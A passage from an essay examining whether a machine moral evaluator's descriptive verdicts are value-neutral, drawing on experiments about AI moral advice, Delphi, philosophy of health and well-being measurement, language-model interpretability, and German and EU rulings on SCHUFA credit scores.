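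One of the recorded reasons was "From the perspective of harm minimization, option B preserves more lives". This closely resembles the outbreak verdict, since it names a criterion and describes how an option meets it. But participants heard it along with the AI's choice of an option, and other recordings cited quite different principles, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the sentence about lives.

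It isn't obvious why reasons helped here and not in the bridge dilemma. Krügel and colleagues gave each person one written piece of advice on one famous dilemma, while Venerina and colleagues' participants listened to the same voice give a dozen strange answers. Reasons may have little effect when people welcome the advice and much more when they would otherwise dismiss it. If so, naming the criterion would matter most when the verdict surprises the council.

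Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested advice based on a criterion much like the evaluator's. Sixty-two American military cadets worked with an assistant for three months, 41 with a humanoid robot and 21 with a human. They then had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the soldiers would kill about 6 million people in total, and sacrificing all the civilians would kill about 4 million.

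After the cadets had chosen, their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths. Thirty of the 62 changed their answer, at almost the same rate with a robot assistant (49%) as with a human one (48%). The assistant then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. About half of the 30 ended up with their original answer.

The cadets already knew roughly how many people would die under each option, so the advice added no new facts, only a view about which number mattered. A councillor who has already seen the figures 30 and 60 is in much the same position when she reads "moral: promotes survival". But the cadets received a recommendation, not a descriptive verdict. All of them received it, so there was no control group to show how many would have changed their minds just from being asked again. Their readiness to switch back also suggests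 that the advice hadn't done much to settle the question for them.

### Changing a rating and changing a response

A conversation may have longer-lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. The chatbot argued for leniency if someone had rated an act above 5 on the nine-point scale, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5.

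When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later it was 4.7. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Ratings of cases that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot didn't change significantly. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them.

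Extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the middle when people rate the same thing twice, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so this drift could be mistaken for the chatbot's influence. The neutral cases don't fully rule this out, because their average was already close to 5. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did rule it out.

The chatbot had much less effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoer. Someone can evidently come to think an act worse without wanting to do anything more about it. A verdict could likewise change how a councillor rates the quarantine without changing her vote, so an experiment on evaluators would have to measure both. However, the chatbot experiment tested deliberate persuasion, so the maker of an evaluator that only prints a verdict could fairly object to the comparison.

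### How people see a machine that judges

Researchers have also asked people what they think of Delphi, the system that predicts crowdworkers' moral judgments. They put it into a humanlike robot and a web page, and participants asked it moral questions. Participants rated both versions highly for moral competence and for seeming moral, but marked them down for not justifying their verdicts. They considered Delphi trustworthy but were hesitant to rely on such systems in future.

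This is the only one of these experiments that gave people bare verdicts from a real evaluator, but it measured impressions, not whether anyone's moral judgment changed. The high scores for moral competence suggest that participants saw Delphi as a judge of right and wrong, although its creators call it a model of what other people think. But the researchers asked about moral competence, so participants might not have thought of Delphi that way unprompted.

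People's stated attitudes are a poor guide to how much influence a machine will have. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared replies from the language model GPT-4 with the columnist's replies to real dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* advice column. The study divided 642 participants into three groups. In the group that saw neither reply, 27% said they would prefer advice from an AI. In the group that read both replies and knew which was which, 47% found the AI's more useful. In the group that read both without knowing, 54% did.

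So a machine's advice does lose some support when its source is disclosed. This is compatible with Krügel and colleagues' finding that disclosure hardly reduces the machine's influence, because a person can prefer a human adviser and still follow a machine's advice. Meincke and colleagues measured which advice people preferred, not whether it changed their minds.

People's willingness to accept a machine's verdict may also depend on the role they think it is playing. In an experiment with 302 participants, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found more support for using AI to check whether others comply with moral standards (an average preference of 46.9) than to make moral decisions (34.5). Participants who considered the checking role were also more likely to mention that an AI has no ulterior motives (35% against 18%). An evaluator that compares plans with a criterion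 looks like a checker, so people may accept it more readily if its maker insists that it only describes. But the maker chose the criterion and can have ulterior motives even if the program can't.

### A comparison still to make

The experiments divide up the question in an awkward way:

| Experiment | What people received | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Elqayam and colleagues | Conditional without a moral word | Inferences to "ought", moral rightness |
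| Wilkinson and colleagues | Conditional about what would have happened | Inferences to "ought" |
| Thompson and colleagues | Conditional for or against an action | Conclusions readers drew |
| Krügel and colleagues, 2023 | Outright advice with an argument | Moral judgment |
| Krügel and colleagues, 2025 | Outright advice, with or without an argument | Moral judgment |
| Venerina and colleagues | Chosen answer, with or without a reason | Agreement with the answer |
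| Tossell and colleagues | Outright advice with a criterion | Choice in a dilemma |
| Teng and colleagues | Persuasive conversation | Ratings of immorality and punishment |
| Meincke and colleagues | Full written advice | Preference for a source |
| Delphi as robot and web page | Bare verdicts | Impressions of the system |

People readily infer an "ought" from a plain conditional, but the conditionals in those experiments didn't come from machines. Machines also readily influence moral judgment, mostly by giving advice. A machine's descriptive verdict would probably influence people too, since it combines a good result with an apparent recommendation, though none of these experiments tested this directly.

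A direct test would give several groups the same facts about the outbreak and vary only the line on the screen. One group would see no verdict. Others would see "promotes survival", "moral", "moral: promotes survival" or "the council ought to seal the quarter". Everyone would say what the council ought to do, how they would vote, and whether the machine had told them to do anything. If "promotes survival" moved people as much as "moral: promotes survival", the maker could drop the word "moral" without changing the effect, and his critics would have been wrong to blame that word. If "moral" alone moved people as much as "moral: promotes survival", readers would be ignoring the criterion, which is what makes the verdict a description.

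Survival has a drawback as a test case because people already think it is good and may infer an "ought" without help from the word "moral". The researchers could add a group that reads "moral: promotes the mayor's revenge". Anyone who became more favourable to the quarantine after reading that would be responding to the label. For Delphi, the obvious test is to compare "it's rude" with "most of the people we asked would call it rude", keeping the question and the crowd the same.

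## Whether an evaluator can be built without taking a moral side

Everyone in such an experiment would read the same facts about the outbreak, but somebody would first have to decide which facts to show them. The maker of the outbreak evaluator made that decision, and several others, before anyone typed in a plan. A program can add up deaths without a moral opinion, but it is much less clear that its maker can decide whose deaths to count without one.

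### From the criterion to the screen

The maker of an evaluator starts by choosing a criterion. If a plan stops a woman from visiting her dying father, an evaluator that tests for survival will ignore this, while one that tests for freedom of movement will consider little besides such restrictions. The maker may have chosen survival simply because deaths are easy to count. A weather service that forecasts rain and not pollen isn't taking sides against people with hay fever. A maker who forecasts deaths can claim much the same neutrality, at least until he calls the forecast "moral".

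Next he has to decide whose survival counts. In the earlier comparison with maximin, 20 of the 30 people who died under the plan lived inside the quarter. Suppose the forecast is worse for them, so that sealing the quarter cuts expected deaths from 54 to 5 among the 900 people outside but raises them from 6 to 25 among the 100 people inside. An evaluator that counts the whole town, or only the people outside, returns "moral: promotes survival". An evaluator that counts only the people inside has to return the opposite verdict from the same plan and forecast.

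A town council should probably count everyone because it has a duty to all its residents, but the claim that it has this duty is normative. A doctor who runs the local clinic might have good reason to ask only about her own patients.

Including everyone doesn't settle how to combine the figures either. Averaging the death rates of the two areas gives each area equal weight whatever its population, so sealing the quarter raises the average from 6% to about 12.8%. Baum and Slavkovik, writing about systems that combine many people's moral preferences, call such combining "a normative decision in its own right". Adding up deaths is also a decision, though its familiarity makes this easy to miss, because it gives every death the same weight and ignores how unevenly the deaths are distributed.

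The period over which deaths are counted matters too. Suppose people who remember the barriers hide their symptoms the following winter, so that a second outbreak kills 60 people instead of 20. Sealing the quarter then saves 30 lives this season but leads to a net 10 more deaths over two years.

So does the unit of measurement. If the people who would die outside are old, with about 10 years left each, and those who would die inside are young, with about 40, sealing the quarter saves lives but loses years of life.

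| What the evaluator counts | Doing nothing | Sealing the quarter | Does sealing promote survival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the whole town | 60 | 30 | Yes |
| Deaths outside the quarter | 54 | 5 | Yes |
| Deaths inside the quarter | 6 | 25 | No |
| Average of the two areas' death rates | 6% | 12.8% | No |
| Deaths in the whole town over two years | 80 | 90 | No |
| Years of life lost in the whole town | 780 | 1,050 | No |

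The maker also has to decide whether cutting deaths from 60 to 59 would be enough for a verdict of "promotes survival", and how certain the forecast has to be. Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, describes an argument by Richard Rudner and Heather Douglas that the required certainty can be a moral question. If a drug may cause heart attacks, fairly weak evidence can justify accepting that it does, because wrongly clearing the drug would be much worse than wrongly suspecting it. With the quarantine, a mistaken "promotes survival" causes needless deaths inside the quarter, and a mistaken "does not promote survival" causes deaths outside it. A maker who has the evaluator return a verdict at 70% certainty has in effect weighed those two mistakes against each other. He could avoid this by having it print the probability and letting the council decide how sure it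 needs to be.

Finally, even careful researchers have trouble finding neutral wording. *NormBank* (2023), a collection of social norms, was meant to describe how people behave without imposing any ethical theory, so its annotators labelled behaviour "expected", "okay" or "unexpected". But its definition of "expected" covers both what duty requires and what will very probably happen. If most residents slip past the barriers at night, staying at home is still expected of them as a duty, even though it is no longer what they will probably do.

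### A similar dispute about health

Philosophers of medicine have already had much of this argument, over a definition of health that also mentions survival. Christopher Boorse proposed in the 1970s that to be healthy is to function normally. An organism functions normally if its parts and processes contribute to its survival and reproduction as much as is statistically typical for its reference class, a comparison group defined by age, sex and race. Since biologists can measure all this, he claimed that facts alone determine who is healthy.

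Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, accepts most of this but objects to the reference classes. Boorse needs them because a level of testosterone that is normal for a man is a sign of disease in a woman. But he can't allow just any class, because if very heavy drinkers had their own, a liver typical of them would count as healthy. Boorse can't exclude that class by saying that being a woman is a normal variation and having a drinker's liver isn't, because his theory is supposed to explain the difference between normal variation and disease.

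Kingma finds no other fact that picks out the right classes. How common a condition is can't settle it, since short-sightedness is very common and queen bees are very rare. Similarity among members can't either, because people with a genetic syndrome can be strikingly alike, and neither can a genetic basis, because Huntington's disease has one too. She concludes that facts determine that she is a woman and that she is short-sighted, but not that "women" is an appropriate class and "short-sighted people" isn't.

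Wiśniewski, a critic, suggested a factual test based on survival. A natural class would qualify if the features its members share don't lower their prospects of survival and reproduction below the average for the species. This test correctly excludes heavy drinkers. Kingma (2012), in *A note on being healthy*, calls it a good suggestion but doubts that it can fully succeed. Women outlive men in nearly all human societies, and men die at higher rates at every age, so the test might also exclude men.

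Boorse has a better reply, which Kingma constructs from his answer to a related objection. Boorse wrote that choosing wood over concrete for a house is evaluative, but that this doesn't make the concepts of wood and concrete value-laden. Likewise, people in medicine could have studied something other than health, but they chose health, and Boorse's reference classes are the ones that health involves.

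Kingma tests this reply on homosexuality. Boorse's theory classes it as a disease because it interferes with reproductive function that is typical of men as a whole. She imagines a rival theory that differs only in also using sexual orientation to define reference classes. On that theory, homosexuality is normal for its class and therefore healthy. Anyone who wants to know whether homosexuality is a disease has to choose between the two theories, and no fact about bodies determines that choice. Kingma allows Boorse the more modest claim that once someone has fixed the reference classes, the theory gives a value-free verdict on each case.

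*A naturalist response to Kingma's critique of naturalist accounts* argues that Boorse's side can defend its choice of classes and goals, which Kingma denies. Perhaps explaining how bodies work gives physiologists a reason to compare women with women but not drinkers with drinkers. The maker of the outbreak evaluator is in a weaker position, since no science of outbreaks needs to count the whole town rather than the quarter, and an epidemiologist would willingly report both.

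Boorse also insisted that calling homosexuality a disease doesn't imply that it is bad or that anyone ought to treat it. The outbreak maker says the same about "moral" and the council's decision. Even if both are right, the choice of classes still matters a great deal to the people classified, because hardly anyone else uses "disease" or "moral" without implying a judgment.

### Mixed claims

Some statements look purely factual but depend on a choice like this. Alexandrova calls them mixed claims: empirical claims about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one term presupposes a value judgment. One of her examples is the finding that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. To test it, psychologists have to decide what well-being is, and they have at least three accounts to choose from: a favourable balance of positive over negative emotions, satisfaction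 with one's life, or flourishing.

The choice rules out some findings in advance. Alexandrova points out that a psychologist who measures well-being by asking people how satisfied they are can never find that someone who complains constantly is doing well. Similarly, the outbreak evaluator can never find a plan moral if it leads to deaths.

"Sealing the quarter cuts deaths in the town from 60 to 30" isn't a mixed claim, because defining a death requires no value judgment. "Sealing the quarter is moral" is mixed, if "moral" is meant in roughly its usual sense. "Sealing the quarter promotes survival" is harder to classify, because it sounds like the claim about deaths but is true only on a particular view of whose survival matters.

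Nagel separated judging that an animal is anaemic from judging that anaemia is bad. He would presumably have removed the evaluator's value judgment by making its verdict conditional. The evaluator would report, "If the moral plan is the one with the fewest deaths in the whole town this season, sealing the quarter is more moral than doing nothing." Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose what follows the "if". Scientists could adopt the community's own view, but communities disagree. They could report results for every view, but there are too many, including the view that well-being is knowledge of God. They could also leave the choice to philosophers or elected politicians, but she rejects this because value judgments come up throughout the research and because scientists learn things that improve their judgments. Psychologists who have studied children in orphanages, for instance,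 have good grounds for thinking that attachment is part of a child's well-being.

These are strong objections to purging a whole science of value judgments. They are weaker against the outbreak evaluator, which makes one simple comparison. Its maker could print six rows of results, as in the table above, without having to settle a moral question at every step. He would still have left some rows out, but a resident who saw six could easily ask for a seventh.

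Alexandrova wants scientists to keep making mixed claims while guarding against two dangers. One is imposition, when researchers measure people's well-being by a standard that those people have good reason to reject. The other is inattention, when researchers don't notice that they have made a value judgment. She gives the example of a UK Treasury economist who told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

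She proposes three rules: researchers should make the value judgments in their methods explicit, check whether their results survive disagreement about those judgments, and consult the people concerned. *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, a summary of her position, adds that the science's legitimacy depends on this openness and not on having found the correct account of well-being. *Positive psychology is value-laden* similarly argues that happiness researchers can make their field more objective by stating their value claims openly.

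The second rule is especially useful for an evaluator because it identifies cases where the maker doesn't need to take a side. Sealing the quarter fails the check because the verdict changes from row to row. But suppose the vaccination campaign would cut deaths to 9 outside the quarter and 1 inside it, with no effect on the following winter. It would then beat doing nothing on every row, and people who disagreed about whose survival matters could all accept the verdict. Someone who opposed compulsory vaccination would still object, but to the criterion rather than the counting.

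### Asking for facts and asking for judgments

Many evaluators learn from examples that people have labelled. A maker who wants to avoid taking a moral side might ask annotators only for facts and then apply a rule himself. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this method gives the same result as asking people to judge.

The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about which dogs may live in an apartment building, and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features. The meal policy, for example, prohibited high sugar content. For each code they collected 2,000 pictures or short texts. Twenty people answered factual questions about each item without seeing the code, such as whether a dog was large. If someone said any of the three features was present, the researchers recorded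 a violation. Another twenty people read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then gave their reasons by choosing from the same three features.

The share of people whose answers amounted to "violation" differed between the two methods by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and pets, although logically the methods should agree. The factual questions usually produced more violations. For meals, the two methods gave significantly different results on 37.8% of the items, and on up to 63% of those that people found hard to agree about.

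Vague wording doesn't explain the gap, because "large" was equally vague for both groups. Missing context doesn't explain it either, because the gap remained when the researchers told a further group what the factual questions were for, such as deciding whether clothes suited an office or school. For 11 of the 12 features, people judging violations were also less likely to find the feature itself. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that they were giving the benefit of the doubt. Wrongly finding a violation may harm a dog's owner, whereas a mistake about the dog's size only misdescribes the dog.

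The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and checked how well the models predicted people's direct judgments of violations. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and predicted too many violations. Using those labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

Balagopalan and colleagues call this a measurement error, which assumes that people's direct judgments are correct. That is reasonable for a system meant to reproduce human judgment. But a strict landlord could reply that the rule prohibits large dogs, and that people who hesitate to call a dog large because its owner might suffer are applying the rule badly. The researchers leave open whether one should settle the facts before judging or judge first and then give reasons. They do show that asking only for facts isn't neutral,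 since it made the resulting models harsher than people are.

Suppose a town forbids close contact between households, and its council wants a program that flags offenders from written reports. The program may well flag more families if its developer trains it on answers to "Was there close contact?" than on answers to "Did they break the rule?" The developer has to choose one of these questions, and the choice matters to the families.

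Later researchers still try to keep facts and judgments apart. For *NoRA* (2026), a dataset about what someone should do next in a scene filmed from their point of view, annotators first listed 5 to 10 visible facts. The instructions told them to avoid words such as "rude" and "irresponsible" when they could describe what they saw instead. Annotators then linked the facts to reasons for acting. The instructions keep moral words out of the list, but annotators still had to use moral judgment to compile it, because they were supposed to pick "normatively salient" facts and so had to decide which details mattered to what the person should do.

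### Correcting Delphi

Jiang and colleagues, who created Delphi, hoped to keep their own values out of it by training it on many other people's judgments. They argue that this gives researchers' opinions a smaller role than programming a machine with moral principles would. They are surely right, but their own opinions still influenced how they tested and corrected the system.

For the test based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights with 213 kinds of people to produce about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone should have every right and counted any disagreement by Delphi as evidence of bias. It disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall and 6.07% of those about people's social and economic status.

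Some of those disagreements might be accurate descriptions. Someone who denies that people from North Korea have a certain right may be reporting conditions there, not approving of them. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", disagreement fell to 0.19% overall and 1.21% for social and economic status. They conclude that Delphi has learned to interpret the two wordings differently. If so, Delphi was partly penalised under the original wording for describing the world as it is. The researchers also acknowledge that the Declaration leaves out some people's views, such as support for slavery. A survey researcher would have to count those views, whatever she thought of them.

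To retrain Delphi as Delphi+, the researchers selected 78,131 queries that visitors had typed into the website, most of them about gender, race or other aspects of identity. Annotators saw Delphi's answers and corrected the ones they thought wrong. Delphi+ disagreed with the Declaration on 0.68% of the original statements, about half Delphi's rate, although its error rate on statements about religion rose from 0.22% to 0.44%. It predicted the original crowd's judgments as well as Delphi had.

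Choosing those queries was a value judgment, but a harmless one for a descriptive project. A pollster's concern about racism may be why she notices that she has too few answers about race, but when she asks more people, they still supply the answers. Testing answers against the Declaration is different because it requires the researchers to decide what the answers should be.

A further version, Delphi-Hybrid, combines Delphi's predictions with rules such as "do not kill", which the researchers drew from Bernard Gert's theory of common morality, and searches for the verdict that best fits both. This is a sensible way to stop a machine from approving of genocide, but because a rule can overrule the crowd, the verdict is no longer a prediction of what the crowd would say.

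### Whether language models keep the questions apart

A maker could also ask a language model for either a description or a judgment. This would work only if the model treats the two requests differently. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* tested six models, since overtaken by newer ones, on stories in which someone witnesses a crime. The crimes ranged from minor to critical, and the culprits from strangers to family members. Each of the 1,296 prompts ended with one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, or "Do you report it?"

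The models gave different answers about what is right and what people do. They almost always called reporting the culprit right, with a median rate above 90% for every model, and the culprit's identity made little difference. They predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the culprit was close to them. In a case where a best friend breaks into a house, for example, o3-mini answered that reporting him is right but that loyalty stops people from doing it. When asked what they would do themselves, the models gave answers closer to what they called right than to what they predicted people would do.

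So a model can give separate answers to a descriptive and a normative question, if the user makes clear which one she is asking. The experiment doesn't show that the descriptive answers are accurate. To check the models' predictions of behaviour, the researchers hired four people to judge 80 of the stories, but asked them whether each crime *should* be reported, which is much closer to the question about rightness. None of the three questions was about what people *think* is right, which is the question Delphi is supposed to answer.

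Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, examined the internals of 14 fairly small open models. In each model, they first identified the ten attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words to later ones) that mattered most to its moral verdicts. To find these heads, they took pairs of short moral phrases that differed by only a few words, copied a head's output from one phrase into the other, and measured how far the model's answer moved.

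To test whether these heads were specific to morality, the researchers then wrote new pairs in which one version was better than the other. In some pairs the difference was moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. In others it concerned prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. In the descriptive pairs, one thing or situation was better than another, but nobody's conduct was at issue. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227.

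The ten heads were not specific to morality. When the prompt contained the word "morally", they accounted for the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs about prudence or manners (a ratio of 1.00). When it didn't, the shares were nearly the same (0.90).

The difference between normative and descriptive pairs was larger but still modest. The heads carried about a fifth more of the effect for normative pairs, and at least half of that difference arose because most of the descriptive pairs were about things, while the normative ones were about people. When Liga and colleagues added 58 descriptive pairs in which something good or bad happens to someone, the heads carried the same share of the effect as for normative pairs, as long as the word "morally" was absent.

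This doesn't show that a model must judge conduct in order to describe what is good for people, because shared machinery doesn't imply a shared meaning. A calculator adds deaths and dollars in the same way, but the totals mean different things. The models could also distinguish the standards. When they were asked what a phrase was "a matter of", their answers matched the human raters' choice of standard 81% to 92% of the time. The descriptive pairs were still about better and worse, so the study didn't compare a moral verdict with a bare fact such as "30 deaths and not 60". The finding gives developers a reason to test whether their models' descriptive answers also express approval, but it doesn't show that they do.

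### A neutral answer to a chosen question

The maker's best defence is to admit all his choices and say that they don't affect the answer. He chose survival, the whole town and a single season for reasons of his own. Given those choices, 30 is less than 60 whatever anyone's values are. Kingma's modest version of Boorse's theory allows this defence. So does a standard that Alexandrova formulates, which counts a mixed claim as impartial if moral and political values play no further part once researchers have settled their measures, methods and standards of evidence.

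The defence works for a full statement of the result. A resident of the quarter who thinks that 25 deaths among 100 people are an outrage can still accept that sealing the quarter cuts this season's deaths in the whole town from 60 to 30, because that sentence includes the choices she objects to. "Moral: promotes survival" omits those choices, so to agree with it as it stands, she would have to agree that the town is the right group to count, or guess that the maker meant something narrower. Alexandrova has a similar reservation about her standard of impartiality. It keeps values out of the later stages of research, but it doesn't prevent researchers from imposing a contested value at the start or failing to notice one.

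The defence also depends on when the maker chose. If he settled on the whole town before he saw any forecast, the verdict could have gone against sealing the quarter. But if he ran all six calculations first and then programmed the evaluator with one that favoured sealing it, the people inside would have good reason to say he had taken a side, even though the figures 60 and 30 would still be correct.

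## When an evaluation is used as advice or as a decision

The maker can't control how people use a verdict, however carefully he chose his criterion. The same words, "Moral: promotes survival", would have different effects in a spreadsheet, in a reply to a worried councillor, and in a system that sends orders to the police.

### One verdict in three settings

Suppose an epidemiologist runs the evaluator on 400 quarantine plans from past outbreaks, including the town's, and publishes the results in a table. The outbreaks ended years ago, so nobody opens the table to find out what to do. A reader will probably treat "moral" as a code for one group of plans, like the ones and zeros in the next column. The maker's claim that he only describes is easiest to believe in this case.

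Suppose that during the outbreak a councillor types "Should I vote to seal the quarter?" into a chat window and the evaluator replies "moral: promotes survival". People expect a reply to bear on the question. If a visitor asks whether to take the coast road and a local man answers "It's quicker", he has recommended the road, although his sentence is only about time. He can cancel the recommendation by adding "but I wouldn't, in this fog". The evaluator's maker could likewise add "this is not advice", but would then have to explain why the chat window accepts requests for advice. The setting makes the verdict a recommendation, at least by whoever put the evaluator there, but it gives the councillor no reason to seal the quarter beyond the 30 lives.

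In the third setting, the council has connected the evaluator to the software that issues its public health orders. Any plan that gets the verdict "moral" goes straight to the police, and any other plan waits for a meeting. A staff member enters the quarantine plan at night, and the police have put up barriers by morning. Nobody has read the verdict, so it hasn't persuaded anyone. Yet it has triggered a legal duty for the residents of the quarter to stay inside. That duty comes from the council's rule and not from the word "moral", so a rule about plans marked "B7" would have had the same effect.

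### The credit score that counted as a decision

Courts have dealt with a company that defended itself much as the maker does. In July 2018 a German woman applied to TeamBank for a loan of 5,000 euros. SCHUFA, the country's dominant credit bureau, sent the bank a score of 85.96% for her. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the bank described this as "significantly increased to high risk" and turned her down, although SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment. The score estimates how likely she is to repay. SCHUFA calculates it by grouping her with people who have similar characteristics and predicting that she will behave as they did.

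She asked SCHUFA to explain the score. It outlined its methods but, citing trade secrecy, refused to say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It also said that it only sent information to its partners, and that they made the actual decisions.

The outcome of the dispute depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself be such a decision.

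In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score can itself be a "decision" under the GDPR. The GDPR doesn't define the term, and the judges considered it broad enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that the credit agency SCHUFA's process was automated. The score also affected applicants significantly because, according to the Wiesbaden court's findings, a bank that received a low score refused the loan "in almost all cases".

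The holding treats calculating a score as an automated decision only when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The judges accepted the Wiesbaden court's account of how the bank relied on the score and didn't investigate the bank themselves. Such a decision can be lawful if it is necessary for a contract between the person and whoever processes her data, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented.

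The judges also wanted people to be able to get an explanation of their scores. If the bank alone had counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have done so because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. A resident of the sealed quarter could also be left without an explanation if the council told her it had followed the evaluator and the evaluator's maker told her he had only described the plan.

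### How much reliance is enough

On this reasoning, whether a score counts as a decision depends on what somebody else does with it. Nathan Genicot points out in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) that the same score could be a decision when one bank treats it as the only test but not when another weighs it with other factors. This is awkward in practice because some of a credit bureau's duties to inform people apply before it processes their data, when it may not know who will use the score or how. Genicot suggests treating every credit bureau score as a decision. He mentions an American law that requires bureaus to disclose scores, and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how anyone uses the scores.

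Later cases resemble the three settings quite closely. An Austrian case from 2025 involved an automatic gate. Datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it within about a minute. The data protection authority found that no human had been involved. It held that the credit agency had made an automated decision by supplying the score, and that the supplier had made one by acting on it. So treating the score as a decision didn't relieve the supplier of responsibility for its own decision.

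When the TeamBank case returned to Wiesbaden, the bank argued that the score was only one of many considerations, which included the applicant's income. The court ruled in November 2025 that the bank's reliance on the score was enough anyway, as PPC Land reports. TeamBank requested a score for every application and had developed a scoring model specifically for that type of loan. The court required an explanation of which data had lowered the woman's score, but not the formula. Earlier that year the CJEU had ruled in another case, summarised in Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025), that companies must give people detailed information about how they reached automated decisions affecting them.

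The nearest thing to the research table is SCHUFA's "base score", which it calculates only for consumers themselves. In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases brought by people who wanted their scores explained. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the judges doubted the right to an explanation covers the base score. But they held that if a score really decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed the ratings against one another. SCHUFA won all four appeals, and a court in Dresden must now examine the scores case by case.

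The judges also made reliance easier to prove. If a refusal follows soon after SCHUFA sends a score, courts will presume that the score caused it. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes this presumption, because banks and SCHUFA used to send rejected applicants back and forth. But she objects that people can now demand a full explanation only after they have lost the loan or the flat. Under a similar rule, the residents of the quarter would not learn how the evaluator counts deaths until the barriers were up.

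Scoring is subject to legal limits even when the score decides nothing. Germany's data protection authorities make this point in *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2026), published days after a new German rule on scoring took effect. Article 22 doesn't prohibit scoring outside its scope, but such scoring still needs a legal basis, like any other use of personal data. Similarly, the maker might be right that his verdict is only a description and still be wrong to publish it, for instance if he knew a mob was waiting for an excuse to barricade the quarter.

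### What the analogy supports

The SCHUFA cases support the criticism that the maker can't settle his evaluator's role by saying that it only describes, because that role also depends on what the council does with the verdicts. Suppose the council has adopted 49 of the last 50 plans that the evaluator called moral, and no plan that it didn't call moral. "It only describes" may then be true of the words on the screen, but it leaves out most of the evaluator's role in the town. If the maker has seen those figures, he can't claim to be surprised when the council seals the quarter.

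The legal analogy is limited. Article 22 protects individuals from decisions based on automated processing of personal data, while the outbreak evaluator compares two totals for a whole town, so the article might not apply even when the evaluator works as a gate. The judges also chose a broad meaning of "decision" partly because a narrow one would have left applicants unprotected. That is a good reason to impose duties on a company, but it doesn't change the meaning of the 85.96% figure, which is still a forecast after the ruling.

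The ruling also didn't oblige banks to follow SCHUFA's scores. A bank that ignored the woman's score and lent her the 5,000 euros would not have breached Article 22. By classifying the score as a decision, the judges made it harder to justify, because automated decisions are prohibited unless an exception applies. If the same reasoning holds in ethics, heavy reliance on the evaluator gives its maker more responsibility but gives the council no more reason to follow its verdict. Even if the council's order is legally binding, a resident behind the barriers can still ask whether the council was right to issue it.

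### Delphi's disclaimer and its other users

Delphi predicts crowdworkers' moral judgments, and its creators tried to limit its role with a disclaimer. Visitors had to accept terms that described it as a tool for studying the promises and "more importantly, the limitations of modeling people's moral judgments". Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, writing for the Carnegie Council, doubted that this would be enough. Visitors who set out to embarrass Delphi soon found its flaws, but ordinary users might miss them and credit it with some moral authority. The name probably added to this risk, because people went to the original Delphi to consult an oracle.

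A disclaimer can cancel a recommendation, as the local man's remark about the fog does, but only for someone who understands it, and another program can't. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a possible component of other AI systems, and they adapted it to detect hate speech and guide a story generator. They also mention later projects that used it to help make chatbot conversations safer and as a "value prior" for software agents, roughly a starting assumption about which actions are acceptable. They argue that regulation and human supervision are not enough because AI systems already make morally significant decisions, such as screening job applicants, too fast and on too large a scale.

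Using Delphi in this way is prescriptive, but the prescription comes from the people who use it, not from its output. A thermometer that reads 17 degrees only measures the temperature. If someone connects it to a boiler and sets the target to 20, the same reading turns on the heating, because that person has decided how warm the house should be. Similarly, a developer who makes an agent avoid whatever Delphi labels "bad" has decided that the agent ought to avoid what the crowd would condemn. The developer's code implements this bridge premise, and people who recommend the arrangement, as Jiang and colleagues do, endorse some version of it, at least for machines.

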